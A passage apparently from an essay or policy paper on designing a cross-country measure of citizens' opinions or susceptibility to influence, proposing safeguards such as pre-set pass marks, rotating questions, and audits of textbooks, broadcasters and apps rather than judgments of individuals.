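Researchers should publish their methods and fix the pass mark before they see the results, so that nobody can move it to suit a government. They could also show the results for several pass marks. But a company that knows the questions can train its users to answer them. Researchers could change some questions each round and publish them afterwards, though this would make it harder to compare one year with another. The OECD recommends introducing new wording by giving the old and new versions to different parts of the same sample. Doing the same here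 would show how much of a change in the results came from the questions.

The most useful safeguard is to examine the people and institutions that exert influence, rather than judge those they influence. An auditor could read the textbooks in A, find out who owns its broadcasters, and ask what its most popular app maximises and which designs the company rejected. Kanwal and Tran separate what a system's software selects from how designers present those selections, and an auditor who did the same could say which of the two needed to change. Everyone's rating would stay in the average, and no official would receive a list of citizens whose opinions had been judged not to count.

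An audit shows what people are exposed to but not how it affects them. Where experiments are possible, researchers could add an estimate for the whole population, for example that between 1 and 2 of A's 7.5 points depend on its schools and broadcasters. This does not require anyone to decide which individuals are free from manipulation.

The auditor also needs access, which the ruler of the trained country would probably refuse. International tables could still list the country's score of 7, with a note that the government had not let anyone examine its schools or broadcaster.
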